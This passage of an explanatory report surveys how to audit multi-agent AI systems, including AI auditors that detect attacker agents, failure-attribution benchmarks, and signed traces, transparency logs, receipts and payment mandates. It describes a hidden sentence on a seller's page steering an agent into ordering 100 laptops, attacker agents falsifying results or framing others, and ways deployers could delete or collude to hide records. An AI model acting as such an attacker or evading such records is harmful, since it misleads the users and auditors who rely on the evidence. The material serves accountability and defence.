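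The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, where it found the attacker 83% of the time, and next worst on delegation to the least capable agent, at 92%. A false figure from an attacker can look just like an honest mistake. False intermediate results are also the attack most like the laptop purchase, in which B passes on a wrong number.

The wording of the auditor's instructions made a large difference. Laws and colleagues compared three versions on seven of the attacks:

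- Instructions adapted from research on ordinary failures asked which agent's mistake led to the wrong answer. Recall was 64%.
- Their own instructions described the attacker's three possible goals. Recall was 96%.
- A longer version also described each of the thirteen attacks briefly. Recall was 97%.

The first version found only 14% of the attackers who extracted one agent's stored tasks, while the second found all of them. The first version missed most of them because its question is about a wrong answer, and this attack doesn't need one.

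### If nobody attacked

Laws and colleagues write that the auditor assumes at most one agent is attacking, but its actual instructions require it to assume that exactly one is, and to choose one even if none is obviously malicious. An auditor that follows these instructions will accuse an innocent agent on every clean trace. Laws and colleagues didn't measure these false accusations, because every trace the auditor judged came from a run with an attacker. They used the clean runs only to measure the protocol's speed.

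Laws and colleagues reply that users need the auditor only when they suspect something has gone wrong. But agents also fail without an attacker, as gpt-6.1-sol did on 9% of the tasks. Suppose U runs 1,000 tasks and an attacker ruins 10 of them. About 89 of the other 990 fail without an attacker. If U has all 99 failures audited and the auditor finds every attacker, 89 of its 99 accusations are still false.

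An auditor may blame someone for an accident that was nobody's fault, even when it is allowed to answer "nobody". *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) simulated 300 accidents among robots in which nobody was at fault. AI judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found the opposite in a simulated supply chain of six agents. With neutral instructions, the AI auditor accused nobody in 7,996 clean cases in which no agent had raised an alarm. The results probably differ because nothing had gone wrong in Arslan's clean cases, whereas Du and Chen showed their judges an accident. U's situation is closer to Du and Chen's, because U will call the auditor after 100 laptops have arrived.

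Arslan's auditor was much less reliable when an agent had raised a false alarm. In those cases, it named an innocent party 34% of the time with one model running the supply chain and 63% with another. Part of the problem was a field in which each agent named the step it suspected. With the first model, when none of the agents suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4% of the time. Deleting the field raised that to 45%. But when at least one agent was right, deleting it lowered accuracy from 71% to 56%.

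This matters for U because C's deployer could add "B's figure looks wrong" to C's signed record, and the auditor might repeat it. Telling the auditor that something is wrong can also make it trace fewer defects. With the first model, Arslan's auditor traced 26% of real defects when its instructions said there was one, and 38% when they left the question open. With the second model, the wording made no difference.

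The assumption of a single attacker also matters. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports that in a test where several agents could be faulty, GPT-5.5's first choice was a faulty agent 68% of the time, but it named exactly the right set in only 8% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. *VerifyMAS* (2026) gives its judge more suitable instructions. The judge can name several agents or none, and is told to leave out agents that only followed a faulty one.

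### Finding mistakes in ordinary failures

Researchers had already used AI models to find the agent at fault in failures that involved no attack. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The decisive step is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments.

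The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step, and it was right 14.2% of the time. All the methods did worse on longer logs, and on the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the right step.

Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus-5 on the complete logs of the benchmark's automatically generated systems. The model identified the agent at fault in 67% of cases and the step at fault in 46%, compared with 51% and 14% for GPT-4o in 2025. When it first drew a graph of how earlier steps had influenced later ones, the figures rose to 71% and 55%. On logs from a larger, hand-designed system, the best results in the paper's comparison were 72% for the agent and 29% for the step.

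The AI auditor's 97% is far higher, but its task was easier. It had at most four suspects, and a normal run took about three hops. It also started with the information that one agent was deliberately misbehaving, whereas in an ordinary failure several agents may have made small mistakes.

The question of which step caused an ordinary failure may not have a single right answer either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore come from judges that gave a defensible answer the benchmark didn't accept.

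Errors that researchers plant can also be easier to find than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple program that looks only at the words in one step at a time. It found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read all the steps so far, found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the planted and natural errors mostly occurred in different kinds of work. Laws and colleagues planted all their attacks, so their auditor may also have benefited from clues in the wording. They could check this by mixing in traces of honest mistakes.

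### Causing harm and being responsible for it

Whether a step was decisive depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and a judge that only reads the log has to guess at that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They propose restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing it sees, and letting it continue.

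In the laptop purchase, B's deployer could restore B to the moment before it read the seller's page and run it many times with and without the hidden sentence. If B asks for 100 laptops only when the sentence is there, the sentence caused the change.

The signed trace lacks the web page, B's memory and the state of B's software, so it isn't enough for this test. Even replaying from a saved copy of the software's state can give misleading results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states from copies with matching hashes, in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs agreed with one another every time, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched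 the original.

Suppose the test shows that B's message caused the order. B's deployer still isn't necessarily to blame. Du and Chen divide the question into four parts, taken from the law of negligence:

- *Duty*: what was each party supposed to do?
- *Breach*: did it fail to do that?
- *Causation*: would the harm have happened anyway?
- *Harm*: what did it cost?

The harm here is 90 unwanted laptops. B's message was one cause, and C's failure to compare the order with U's signed request for 10 was another. If the contracts require every agent to make that comparison, both deployers breached a duty. If only C had to make it, B may have caused the harm even though its deployer breached no duty.

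Shared causes like this may be common. Du and Chen ran a group of agents on maths problems, with one agent responsible for combining the others' answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the error and the agent that should have caught it were both causes, so an auditor that named only one would have left out the other. Culpability also depends on the agents' duties as well as the facts. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases.

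Separating causation from culpability also protects honest agents from being framed. Suppose C's deployer secretly tells C to order 100 laptops whenever B is on the path, and 10 otherwise. B's involvement is then a cause of the harm, although B did nothing wrong. Du and Chen simulated attacks of this kind in 600 incidents. The innocent agent became a cause in all of them, but they never found it culpable, because their method requires proof from the agent's own signed messages that it breached a duty.

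The method requires someone to write the duties in advance as rules that software can check. It also needs software that an auditor can rerun exactly, and it assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, their method produced no false accusations but missed some of the responsibility. The seller's hidden sentence reached B through a web page, so an auditor with only the signed messages could trace the 100 back to B but not to the seller.

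## Can witnesses outside the chain fill the gaps?

Every record in the signed trace comes from U or from a company that handled the task, so U can't learn about an action that these companies left out. But the shop also saw C's order. Some designs collect evidence from outsiders like the shop, while others have outsiders monitor the agents' logs.

### A receipt from the shop

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs the record. The agent and the company that runs it hold none of the signing keys. In the laptop purchase, Sello would work as follows:

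1. U creates a pair of encryption keys. The public one goes into C's access token, which the issuer signs so that nobody can swap in a different key.
2. C presents the token and orders 100 laptops. The shop checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The shop writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, a hash of the order and a hash of its own reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with U's public key, signs the result and sends it to a public log.
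5. U hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt filed under that hash.
6. U checks that each receipt is really in the log and that the shop's signature is valid, then decrypts the receipt.

Suppose C ordered 100 laptops but reported ordering 10. U can't detect this from the signed trace. With Sello, U can ask C's deployer for the order C sent. If the deployer produces an order for 10, its hash won't match the one in the shop's receipt.

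Even if C recorded nothing, the receipt shows that somebody used C's token to place an order at 9:04. U can't work out the quantity from the hash, but it can ask the shop for the order and check it against the hash. The shop could also state the quantity in an optional field that only U could read.

Figuera addresses the case where an owner's agent calls services directly. In a longer chain, U must make sure that C's token contains U's key instead of the deployer's. U also needs an exact copy of the token, or at least its hash, to find the receipts. If an authorization server issues a new token at every hop, U may never see the one that C used.

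The shop also doesn't know what happened before the order arrived, so its receipt can't show whether the 100 came from B or C. But agents can also act as services, so C could sign a receipt for B's request. That receipt would supply the acknowledgment that the Verified Execution Trace lacks.

Sello also makes it harder for a company to disown its signatures by reporting its key as stolen, which Flores's registry allows. Receipts stay valid if the log's clock shows they entered before the key was revoked. The drawback is that a thief's forgeries also stay valid if they entered the log before then.

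### Receipts that never appear

An empty log doesn't prove that C did nothing, because C may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts. Figuera suggests that certain services could publish a regular signal during a task, so that a missing signal would look suspicious. But C's deployer could block signals that pass through its systems, and a signal from the shop wouldn't show whether C had privately asked another agent a question.

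The log's operator can also leave receipts out of an answer. If twenty receipts match U's request and the log returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. U could download the whole log, or search several logs that hold copies.

A dishonest shop is a harder problem, because the shop that paid C's deployer a commission could also agree with the deployer on a false receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, such as the shop and a payment company, but this is only a rule of thumb. The shop might not even need to lie, since an accurate receipt for laptops at 640 euros wouldn't show the commission or B's cheaper offer.

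The main obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. The shop would be signing evidence that a customer could use against it, and would gain little unless a law, a payment network or its customers demanded receipts. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond in tests with a simulated log, so computing time isn't the reason for the lack of adoption.

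### How a log proves that it hasn't changed

If nobody else has a copy of C's signed hash chain, C's deployer can delete the laptop order, recompute every later hash and sign the records again.

A *transparency log* prevents this by giving outsiders something to compare the log with. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes such logs for the certificates that secure web traffic. By watching the logs, the newspaper can discover a false certificate for news.example, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one.

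In this example of a log with four records, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the records.

1. *Append.* As in Liu and Yu's Merkle variant, the log combines the hashes in pairs, which gives R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)). It then signs a *checkpoint*, which contains R₄ and the number of records.
2. *Inclusion proof.* To prove that the shop's receipt is record 3, the log gives U two hashes, h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). U computes h₃ from the receipt, combines it with these and checks that the result is R₄. In a log of a million records, U would need only about 20 hashes.
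3. *Consistency proof.* After four more records arrive, the new final hash is R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ R′), where R′ covers records 5 to 8. The log provides R′, and anyone who kept the old checkpoint can confirm that R₄ is still part of R₈. If the operator had changed record 2, the old R₄ would no longer fit.
4. *Witness co-signing.* An independent witness remembers the last checkpoint it accepted. It signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof between them.

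The witness is necessary because an operator could keep two versions of the log, showing U one that contains the shop's receipt and U's insurer one that omits it. Each version would be consistent with its own past, so neither U nor the insurer would notice. An honest witness would refuse to sign checkpoints from both. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users of a log require signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

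### Watching a private log

C's deployer may not want to send its records to anyone. In Mih's (2026) *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, the deployer keeps the records and sends only checkpoints to the witnesses. Each checkpoint repeats the size and final hash from the one before, and the witness compares these with the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, the witness must treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering, not as an error the deployer can fix by retrying. The deployer also declares the longest it will go between checkpoints, so a missing one is noticeable.

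If the deployer sends a checkpoint every hour, it can't delete, reorder or replace the morning's records after noon without being caught by the witness or by an auditor who asks for them. A signed count of the records would expose a deletion but not a replacement. Records made since the last checkpoint are no better protected than those in an ordinary private log, so the deployer could delete an 11:20 entry at 11:50.

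Checkpoints could also help with the forgery in which A signs a second version of its record to cut out B. If A's deployer must log each handover at the time of signing, a backdated version signed a month later would appear in the log after a month of witnessed checkpoints. An auditor who asked for its position in the log would see that its timestamp was false.

However, Mih acknowledges that a witnessed log can't prove that the deployer recorded every action or has no second log. The witnesses also can't judge whether the records are true, because they see only checkpoints.

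### A custodian for agents' records

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) defines SCITT, a general system that the IETF published as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Most of the paper's examples concern software suppliers, but the system can handle other signed statements.

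Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes a version for agents. C's deployer signs the records, and an independent custodian keeps them. The deployer must make exactly one record for each important action, such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. Each record contains a link to the one before:

linkᵢ = SHA-256(hash of contents ‖ linkᵢ₋₁ ‖ time ‖ agent identifier).

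The custodian can check this link without reading the contents. Before it accepts a record, it also checks that the sequence number is one higher than the last and that the deployer captured the record no more than 300 seconds before submitting it.

Once the custodian has the laptop order as record 7, C's deployer can't quietly delete or rewrite it. If the deployer instead skips record 7 and submits record 8, the custodian rejects record 8. Emirdag suggests that such gaps can reveal suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures actions, but there is no gap if nobody recorded the order in the first place.

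Each agent also has its own chain. C's record has an optional field for naming a parent record, so C can leave B out. The custodian protects each agent's history but doesn't prove how work passed between the agents, so U would still need signed handovers.

Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian and a deployer can collude to invent, suppress or change evidence. Even without collusion, a custodian that the deployer pays would have a reason to keep its customer happy.

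The draft also says that SCITT guarantees that two auditors can't see different versions of the same chain. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) more cautiously notes that registration alone doesn't assure this for someone who checks a receipt offline. They would also need consistency proofs, and somebody would have to monitor the log. Toraman's view is safer because SCITT requires receipts to support inclusion proofs but leaves consistency proofs optional.

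Emirdag's proposal is an individual draft with a stated expiry date of 15 October 2026.

### Receipts without a custodian

In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), an auditor needs only the records and a public key from a trusted source. The scheme requires no custodian, log or network connection, so it suits systems that are cut off from the internet.

Each record contains a hash of the previous line exactly as the deployer stored it, including the signature. Programs that would order the fields differently therefore compute the same hash, which removes one cause of false alarms, but they must still agree on the order to check the signatures.

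Sahu acknowledges that the deployer can still rewrite the history or delete the latest records. The format would help a company that suspects its storage administrator of tampering, but it gives U little protection against the company itself.

Some newer drafts focus on a record's claims about the outside world. In Mih's (2026) *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, the deployer also records actions that its software blocked. An order that C has sent counts as "dispatched" and becomes "confirmed" only when the record includes a hash of the shop's reply. Another field shows whether the checking software observed the action directly or relied on a report.

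These labels stop an honest deployer from mistaking an attempted order for a completed one. A dishonest deployer could still invent a reply and hash it, and U would need evidence from the shop to find out. Toraman has proposed a separate document that lets an auditor check payments against a public ledger. If U had paid through such a ledger, the auditor would see that 59,000 euros had been paid for 100 laptops, whatever C's deployer had recorded.

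### Witnesses that rerun the work

An outsider could also check whether an agent's software did what it was supposed to do. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that does this for networks of computers run by different organisations. Each computer has a group of others as its witnesses. With agents, it would work like this:

1. B adds its request to a hash-chained log and sends the request to C with a signed statement of the log's latest hash.
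2. C adds the request to its own log and returns a signed acknowledgment.
3. B and C forward each other's signed statements to the other's witnesses.
4. B's witnesses ask for B's log and check that all of B's signed statements fit into one chain.
5. They run their own copy of B's software on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the outputs in the log.

In step 3, B would routinely forward A's signed statement to A's witnesses, so U's auditor wouldn't have to think of asking B for its copy when A signs two conflicting records. If A kept two logs, the statements wouldn't fit into one chain. If A put both messages in one log, a rerun would show that the software should have sent only one.

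PeerReview also distinguishes *exposed* agents, against which there is proof, from *suspected* agents, which haven't answered their witnesses. Suspicion lasts only until the agent responds, so an honest agent whose server crashed can clear itself. Under the theorem about dropped tasks, that agent would count as malicious.

These guarantees require every agent to be honest or have at least one honest witness. With 1,000 agents, of which up to 10% are dishonest, 100 witnesses per agent would ensure this. If the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that some agent has only dishonest witnesses, the paper's formula gives nine per agent.

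Rerunning the software proves misconduct only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, as Haeberlen and colleagues assume. But a language model may write "10" in one run and "100" in the next, so a different result wouldn't prove that B's deployer had cheated. The witnesses could run the model 1,000 times and become suspicious if it never wrote "100". But that evidence would be statistical, so PeerReview could no longer guarantee that an honest party is never exposed.

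It might be more practical to treat the model's response as a recorded input and rerun only the harness. If the harness behaves the same way every time, witnesses could check that it passed on the model's text unchanged and enforced a limit of 10 laptops. The model's provider would have to sign the response, because otherwise the deployer could alter the recorded input too. Even then, the rerun wouldn't show whether the model's decision was sensible.

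False information from outside causes the same problem here as it does for signed records. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. B's deployer could log a price that no shop had quoted, and the rerun would still match.

### Which failures each design detects

The table assumes that the key registry is correct and that the necessary services, custodians and witnesses take part. The collusion column lists who could defeat the design by working together.

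| Design | Alteration | Splice | Silent hop | Withheld final records | Collusion | False content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified Execution Trace | Yes, once an honest agent has signed a later record | Yes | No | Yes, because the last record isn't addressed to U | A and C, unless B provides its copy | No |
| Sello | Yes, once the receipt is in the log | Only if agents issue receipts too | Yes, if the agent calls a service that issues receipts | Yes, if the log returns every receipt | C's deployer and the shop | A false report of a call, but not a false receipt |
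| Private log with witnessed checkpoints | Yes, after the next checkpoint | No | No | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | The deployer and the witnesses | No |
| SCITT agent profile | Yes, once the custodian has the record | No | No | Yes, once the custodian has them | The deployer and the custodian | No |
| Offline action receipts | Only by somebody without the deployer's key | No | No | No | None needed, as the deployer can rewrite the log alone | No |
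| PeerReview | Yes | Yes, if B is honest | Only if an honest agent sent or received a message | The agent remains suspected until it provides them | An agent and all its witnesses, or two agents that hide messages to each other | Wrong outputs if the software is predictable, but not false outside information |

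## What would it take to keep such records in practice?

Signing and checking records takes very little computing time. Keeping them confidential is harder, as is preserving them for as long as a dispute might last. Few companies have to keep signed records.

### Milliseconds beside a slow model

Pastor and colleagues tested Ads.chain with two signature algorithms, RSA and ECDSA, on servers of several sizes and under several loads. For each test, they reported the added delay at the 99th percentile, which only about one request in a hundred exceeds.

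| Added delay at the 99th percentile | ECDSA, average test | ECDSA, worst test | RSA, average test | RSA, worst test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher, per ad space | 0.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 2.4 ms | 4.4 ms |
| Sell-side platform, per sale | 2.6 ms | 4.4 ms | 8.7 ms | 14.4 ms |

The figures of 0.20 and 2.6 milliseconds are averages across the tests, although the paper's abstract presents them as upper limits. Even the worst ECDSA figure is small compared with the length of an auction, which can be up to 300 milliseconds. RSA is a poorer choice because it signs more slowly. A page with ten ads needs ten signatures, which would add about 24 milliseconds with RSA and 2 with ECDSA.

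A live system would probably be somewhat slower. The test servers had already stored one another's public keys, so the figures leave out the time to fetch a new company's certificate. The sell-side platform, second in the chain, also had only the publisher's signature to check, while the buyer's platform at the end of a four-company sale has to check three.

Agents spend far more time running the model than handling signatures. According to Dalugoda, checking one Ed25519 signature takes under 100 microseconds, so the 55 checks on a ten-agent path would take less than 5.5 milliseconds in total. Laws and colleagues use the same type of signature, as do Liu and Yu. Laws and colleagues measured about 45 seconds for an ordinary task with only three hops. Their breakdown covers delegation, memory retrieval, the work itself and the cryptography, but does not separately list the time spent sending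 the growing trace from one company to the next.

The share of time spent on records looks larger when the model is fast. In Liu and Yu's working system, which used a small model that wrote a short answer in about 681 milliseconds, a task took 770.8 milliseconds without records and 813.1 with co-signatures, an increase of 5.5%. Creating the record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, so a good part of the 42-millisecond difference came from something else, probably extra messages and ordinary variation. With 30 tasks per condition, the 5.5% figure is imprecise.

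All the services in that test ran on one laptop. The separate test on three Amazon servers used a real network but no model. Creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds and checking one took 5.0 milliseconds. That test also left out encrypted connections and the managed services in which many companies keep their signing keys. Such a service adds a network call for every signature, and a co-signed hop needs three signatures.

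A busy shop would notice the computing load of signing before it noticed the delay. Figuera estimates that signing receipts for 1,000 calls a second would use almost half of one processor core. A customer could check a day's 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

### Ten hops in bytes

An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long. Many organisations plan to replace such signatures with ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA is also fast, but its signatures are 2,420 bytes long at the lowest of its three security levels and 3,309 at the middle one.

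| Signatures only | Ed25519 | ML-DSA, lowest level | ML-DSA, middle level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Ten hops, one signature each | 640 bytes | 24,200 bytes | 33,090 bytes |
| Ten co-signed hops, three signatures each | 1,920 bytes | 72,600 bytes | 99,270 bytes |
| Total sent over ten hops if each agent forwards the whole chain, with one signature per hop | 3,520 bytes | 133,100 bytes | 181,995 bytes |

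The last row grows faster than the path because the first signature is sent ten times, the second nine times, and so on, for a total of 55 copies. A path of twenty hops would need 210 copies.

The rest of each record takes additional space. One delegation in Liu and Yu's working system produced 2,096 bytes of evidence with co-signatures and 1,868 with the simpler linked list. Dalugoda estimates 4 to 8 kilobytes for a token with ten hops. That token contains eleven signatures encoded as text, so switching to middle-level ML-DSA would increase its size to roughly 52 to 56 kilobytes.

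This could cause a problem because Dalugoda's token can travel in the header of a web request, and several common web servers by default reject a header field longer than about 8 kilobytes. The sender can instead pass a short reference and leave the token on a server. But then the receiver needs a connection to that server, and Dalugoda designed the token to work offline.

Storage is a smaller burden. In tests of agents that answer questions with tools, *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) reports an average receipt of 1,876 bytes alongside a trace of 11,243 bytes, and says receipts added 16.9% to storage. At a million tasks a day, traces and receipts of that size would fill about 13 gigabytes a day, or 5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard disk.

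Advertising is different because of its volume. At a trillion ads a day and four signatures per sale, the signatures alone would take up about a quarter of a petabyte a day with ECDSA, or 13 petabytes with ML-DSA at its middle security level. These figures cover only finished chains, not the copies that losing bidders receive.

### What a trace gives away

Suppose U's request for 10 laptops includes "up to 700 euros each". The whole trace travels with the task, so C sees that limit. If C's deployer earns a commission from a shop, the deployer now knows how much it can charge before U objects. C also sees the list of agents that U allows, the model that A chose and the price that B found.

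The result carries the same information back to U, who learns that A's deployer relied on B and C. This reveals the deployer's suppliers, and U might hire them directly next time. In other tasks, the request itself could be the most sensitive part, for example if a hospital's prompt names a patient.

Much of this information circulates even in systems without signatures. In the systems that Laws and colleagues studied, each agent forwards the user's task and every agent's results. The trace adds names, times and the exact wording of every handover. Its signatures also let anyone who obtains a leaked copy prove that it is genuine. This is part of why the advertising industry chose codes that outsiders can't check.

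A trace does help after a leak. Laws and colleagues point out that agents may forward private information without the user's knowledge, and that without a verifiable record it is hard to tell which agents received it. A complete trace gives U a list of the recipients, but not of anyone they passed the information to outside the protocol.

Removing names from a record after it is signed can damage it as evidence. Dalugoda's tokens are signed but not encrypted, and they may count as personal data under EU law if they identify the person who authorised the task. A company can remove that person's details before forwarding a token, but the main signature covers those details and will no longer verify. Dalugoda recommends starting with an identifier that means nothing to outsiders.

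### Signing a hash instead of the text

A record can contain a hash of the text while the text itself goes only to those who need it. Liu and Yu's records do this with each agent's output.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short order, however. If a rival knows that the sentence is "Buy some number of this model from the shop", it can hash the sentence with every number from 1 to 10,000 and see which result matches. This takes a fraction of a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random number r, so that the record contains

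c = H(r ‖ text).

B's deployer sends r and the text to C, and to an auditor if there is a dispute. The rival can't test its guesses without r. B's deployer can't switch to a different text later, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

If the deployer hashes the quantity, the price and the supplier separately, each with its own random number, it can show the auditor the quantity and keep the price secret. Some of the OAuth drafts hide agents' names from later recipients for similar reasons.

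Hashing also makes deletion possible. If a person asks a company to erase their data, the company can destroy the text and the random number. The hash stays in the record, and every signature and link still verifies.

But the company can also delete the text to get rid of evidence. If B's deployer deletes the order for 100 laptops and C's deployer has lost its copy, the auditor has a valid chain of hashes but cannot find out where 10 became 100. The contracts would need to specify who keeps the text, for how long, and what happens if it is missing.

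Hiding the text also weakens the checks during the task. C can't compare its order with U's signed request if it sees only a hash of that request. The AI auditor that found 97% of the attackers in its share of the tests also used the text of each step. For purchases, a reasonable compromise would be to leave limits such as "no more than 10" readable and hash the rest. U's price limit would also be hashed, since any agent that can read it can exploit it.

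### When an old signature stops being evidence

U might discover the overcharge years later. In England, for instance, a company usually has six years to sue over a broken contract. Ed25519 signatures from 2026 may be weaker evidence by then, even if nobody has changed the records.

The designs for agents and for ads depend on Ed25519, ECDSA or RSA. A powerful enough quantum computer could break all three, so NIST standardised replacements such as ML-DSA.

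No such computer is publicly known, but somebody could build one, or find a mathematical weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit, while U still needs its evidence. A company that needs its records to last should plan for either possibility.

Suppose that in 2030 somebody publishes a way to compute an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Anyone could then sign an order for 100 laptops in the name of C's deployer and date it 2026. If U sues in 2031 over the real 2026 order, the deployer can claim it was forged this way. The signature on the order would not disprove that, because a forged one would also verify.

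U can protect itself with a *timestamp* from an independent service, for which the IETF has had a protocol since 2001:

1. When the trace arrives, U hashes all of it and sends the hash to the service, which doesn't see the contents.
2. The service adds the current time and signs both.
3. In 2031, an auditor hashes the trace again, compares the result with the timestamp and checks the service's signature.

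If C's signature algorithm has been broken by 2030, a forger could imitate C's signature but couldn't obtain a timestamp from 2026, as long as the timestamping service's own algorithm is still secure. A 2026 timestamp shows that the signature existed before the break, so C's deployer would have to argue that someone else had C's key in 2026. The timestamp also helps if the deployer later reports the key as stolen or the key's certificate has expired.

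U has to hash the signatures as well as the messages. In the Verified Execution Trace, each record contains the hash of the previous message without its signature. A timestamp on the last record alone would therefore fix the wording of the earlier messages, but it wouldn't show that A and B had signed them by then.

One timestamp can cover many traces. If U combines the hashes of a million traces as a transparency log does, the service signs only the final hash. Each trace then needs about 20 further hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that it was included.

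Timestamps also need renewing. Before the service's algorithm becomes unsafe, U has to obtain a new timestamp that covers both the trace and the old timestamp, since one obtained after the algorithm is broken can't rule out a forgery. If the hash function is the weak part, U must hash the original trace again with a stronger function, because hashing only the old timestamp would leave the trace dependent on the weak hash.

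The original signers could also re-sign their old records with ML-DSA. That depends on their cooperation, and C's deployer has no reason to renew the evidence against itself. For new records, each party could sign with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and verifiers could require both signatures. A forger would have to break both algorithms, but the signatures for ten hops would take up about 34 kilobytes.

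None of this restores secrecy. Figuera's receipts sit in a public log, encrypted so that only U can read them. If somebody breaks that encryption in 2030, anyone with an old copy of the log will be able to read the receipts, even if those in the public log have since been re-encrypted.

### Payment mandates

Payment companies have a direct reason to keep evidence, because customers dispute charges. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called *mandates*. In the original design, a user who is present approves a specific basket of goods and its price, while a user who will be away signs limits in advance, such as 10 laptops for no more than 6,000 euros in total.

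*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), which Fortune republished in August, describes a dispute such evidence should settle. You tell an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and it orders one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from your account, the agent provider's shows your instruction, and the payment service's shows the charge. All three can be accurate, yet nothing links the charge to the task you gave the agent.

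One cause is that the permission may be older than the instruction. You may have let the agent use your account weeks ago, so the retailer sees a valid token and accepts the order. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider.

In Luitel's remedy, the provider first turns your request into rules that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". You approve the rules, and the provider signs a record that ties them to your account, the agent and a random task reference. The reference travels with every request. At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with the rules and refuses it, even though the token would allow it. Each company then keeps a record under the same reference.

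According to Luitel, AP2 meets some of these requirements, because its records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. Retention matters most for U, because a mandate is useful in 2031 only if somebody has kept it.

A mandate would let the shop refuse C's order for 100 laptops. If the order went through anyway, the mandate would prove that U had approved only 10. It wouldn't by itself show whether B or C had changed the number, so the firms would still need signed handovers to settle that.

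A valid mandate can also be used twice, much as C could spend the same token budget ten times. To prevent this in AP2, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes keeping a list of the random numbers already used and comparing each request with the context that the user approved. These extra checks took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, even at 10,000 requests a second. Checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds of this, and the list took 1.0.

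### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest existing duty to keep logs. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

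The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, but an agent that buys laptops would normally fall outside it. The logging rules also don't require signatures, hash links or any connection between one company's log and the next. An auditor who relied on those rules would get separate logs, each written by one of the companies under investigation.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. As Luitel describes it, the bill covers agents that a user authorises to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. These agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for the user. NIST would have to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records.

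This would go further than the EU's rules for an ordinary purchase, but the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the companies involved. A's record of its own actions could satisfy the bill without showing what B did next. It is also unclear whether B and C would count as U's agents, since U has no contract with the firms that run them.

NIST has started work without waiting for the bill. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper on how agents can show what they are allowed to do and on whose behalf, and how they can leave records that others can check. By late August it was reviewing comments. Luitel notes that the first stage covers agents inside one organisation and excludes those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. That leaves cases like the laptop purchase for later, but it is a sensible place to start because one organisation can control both its agents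 and its logs.

### Which agents sign anything today?

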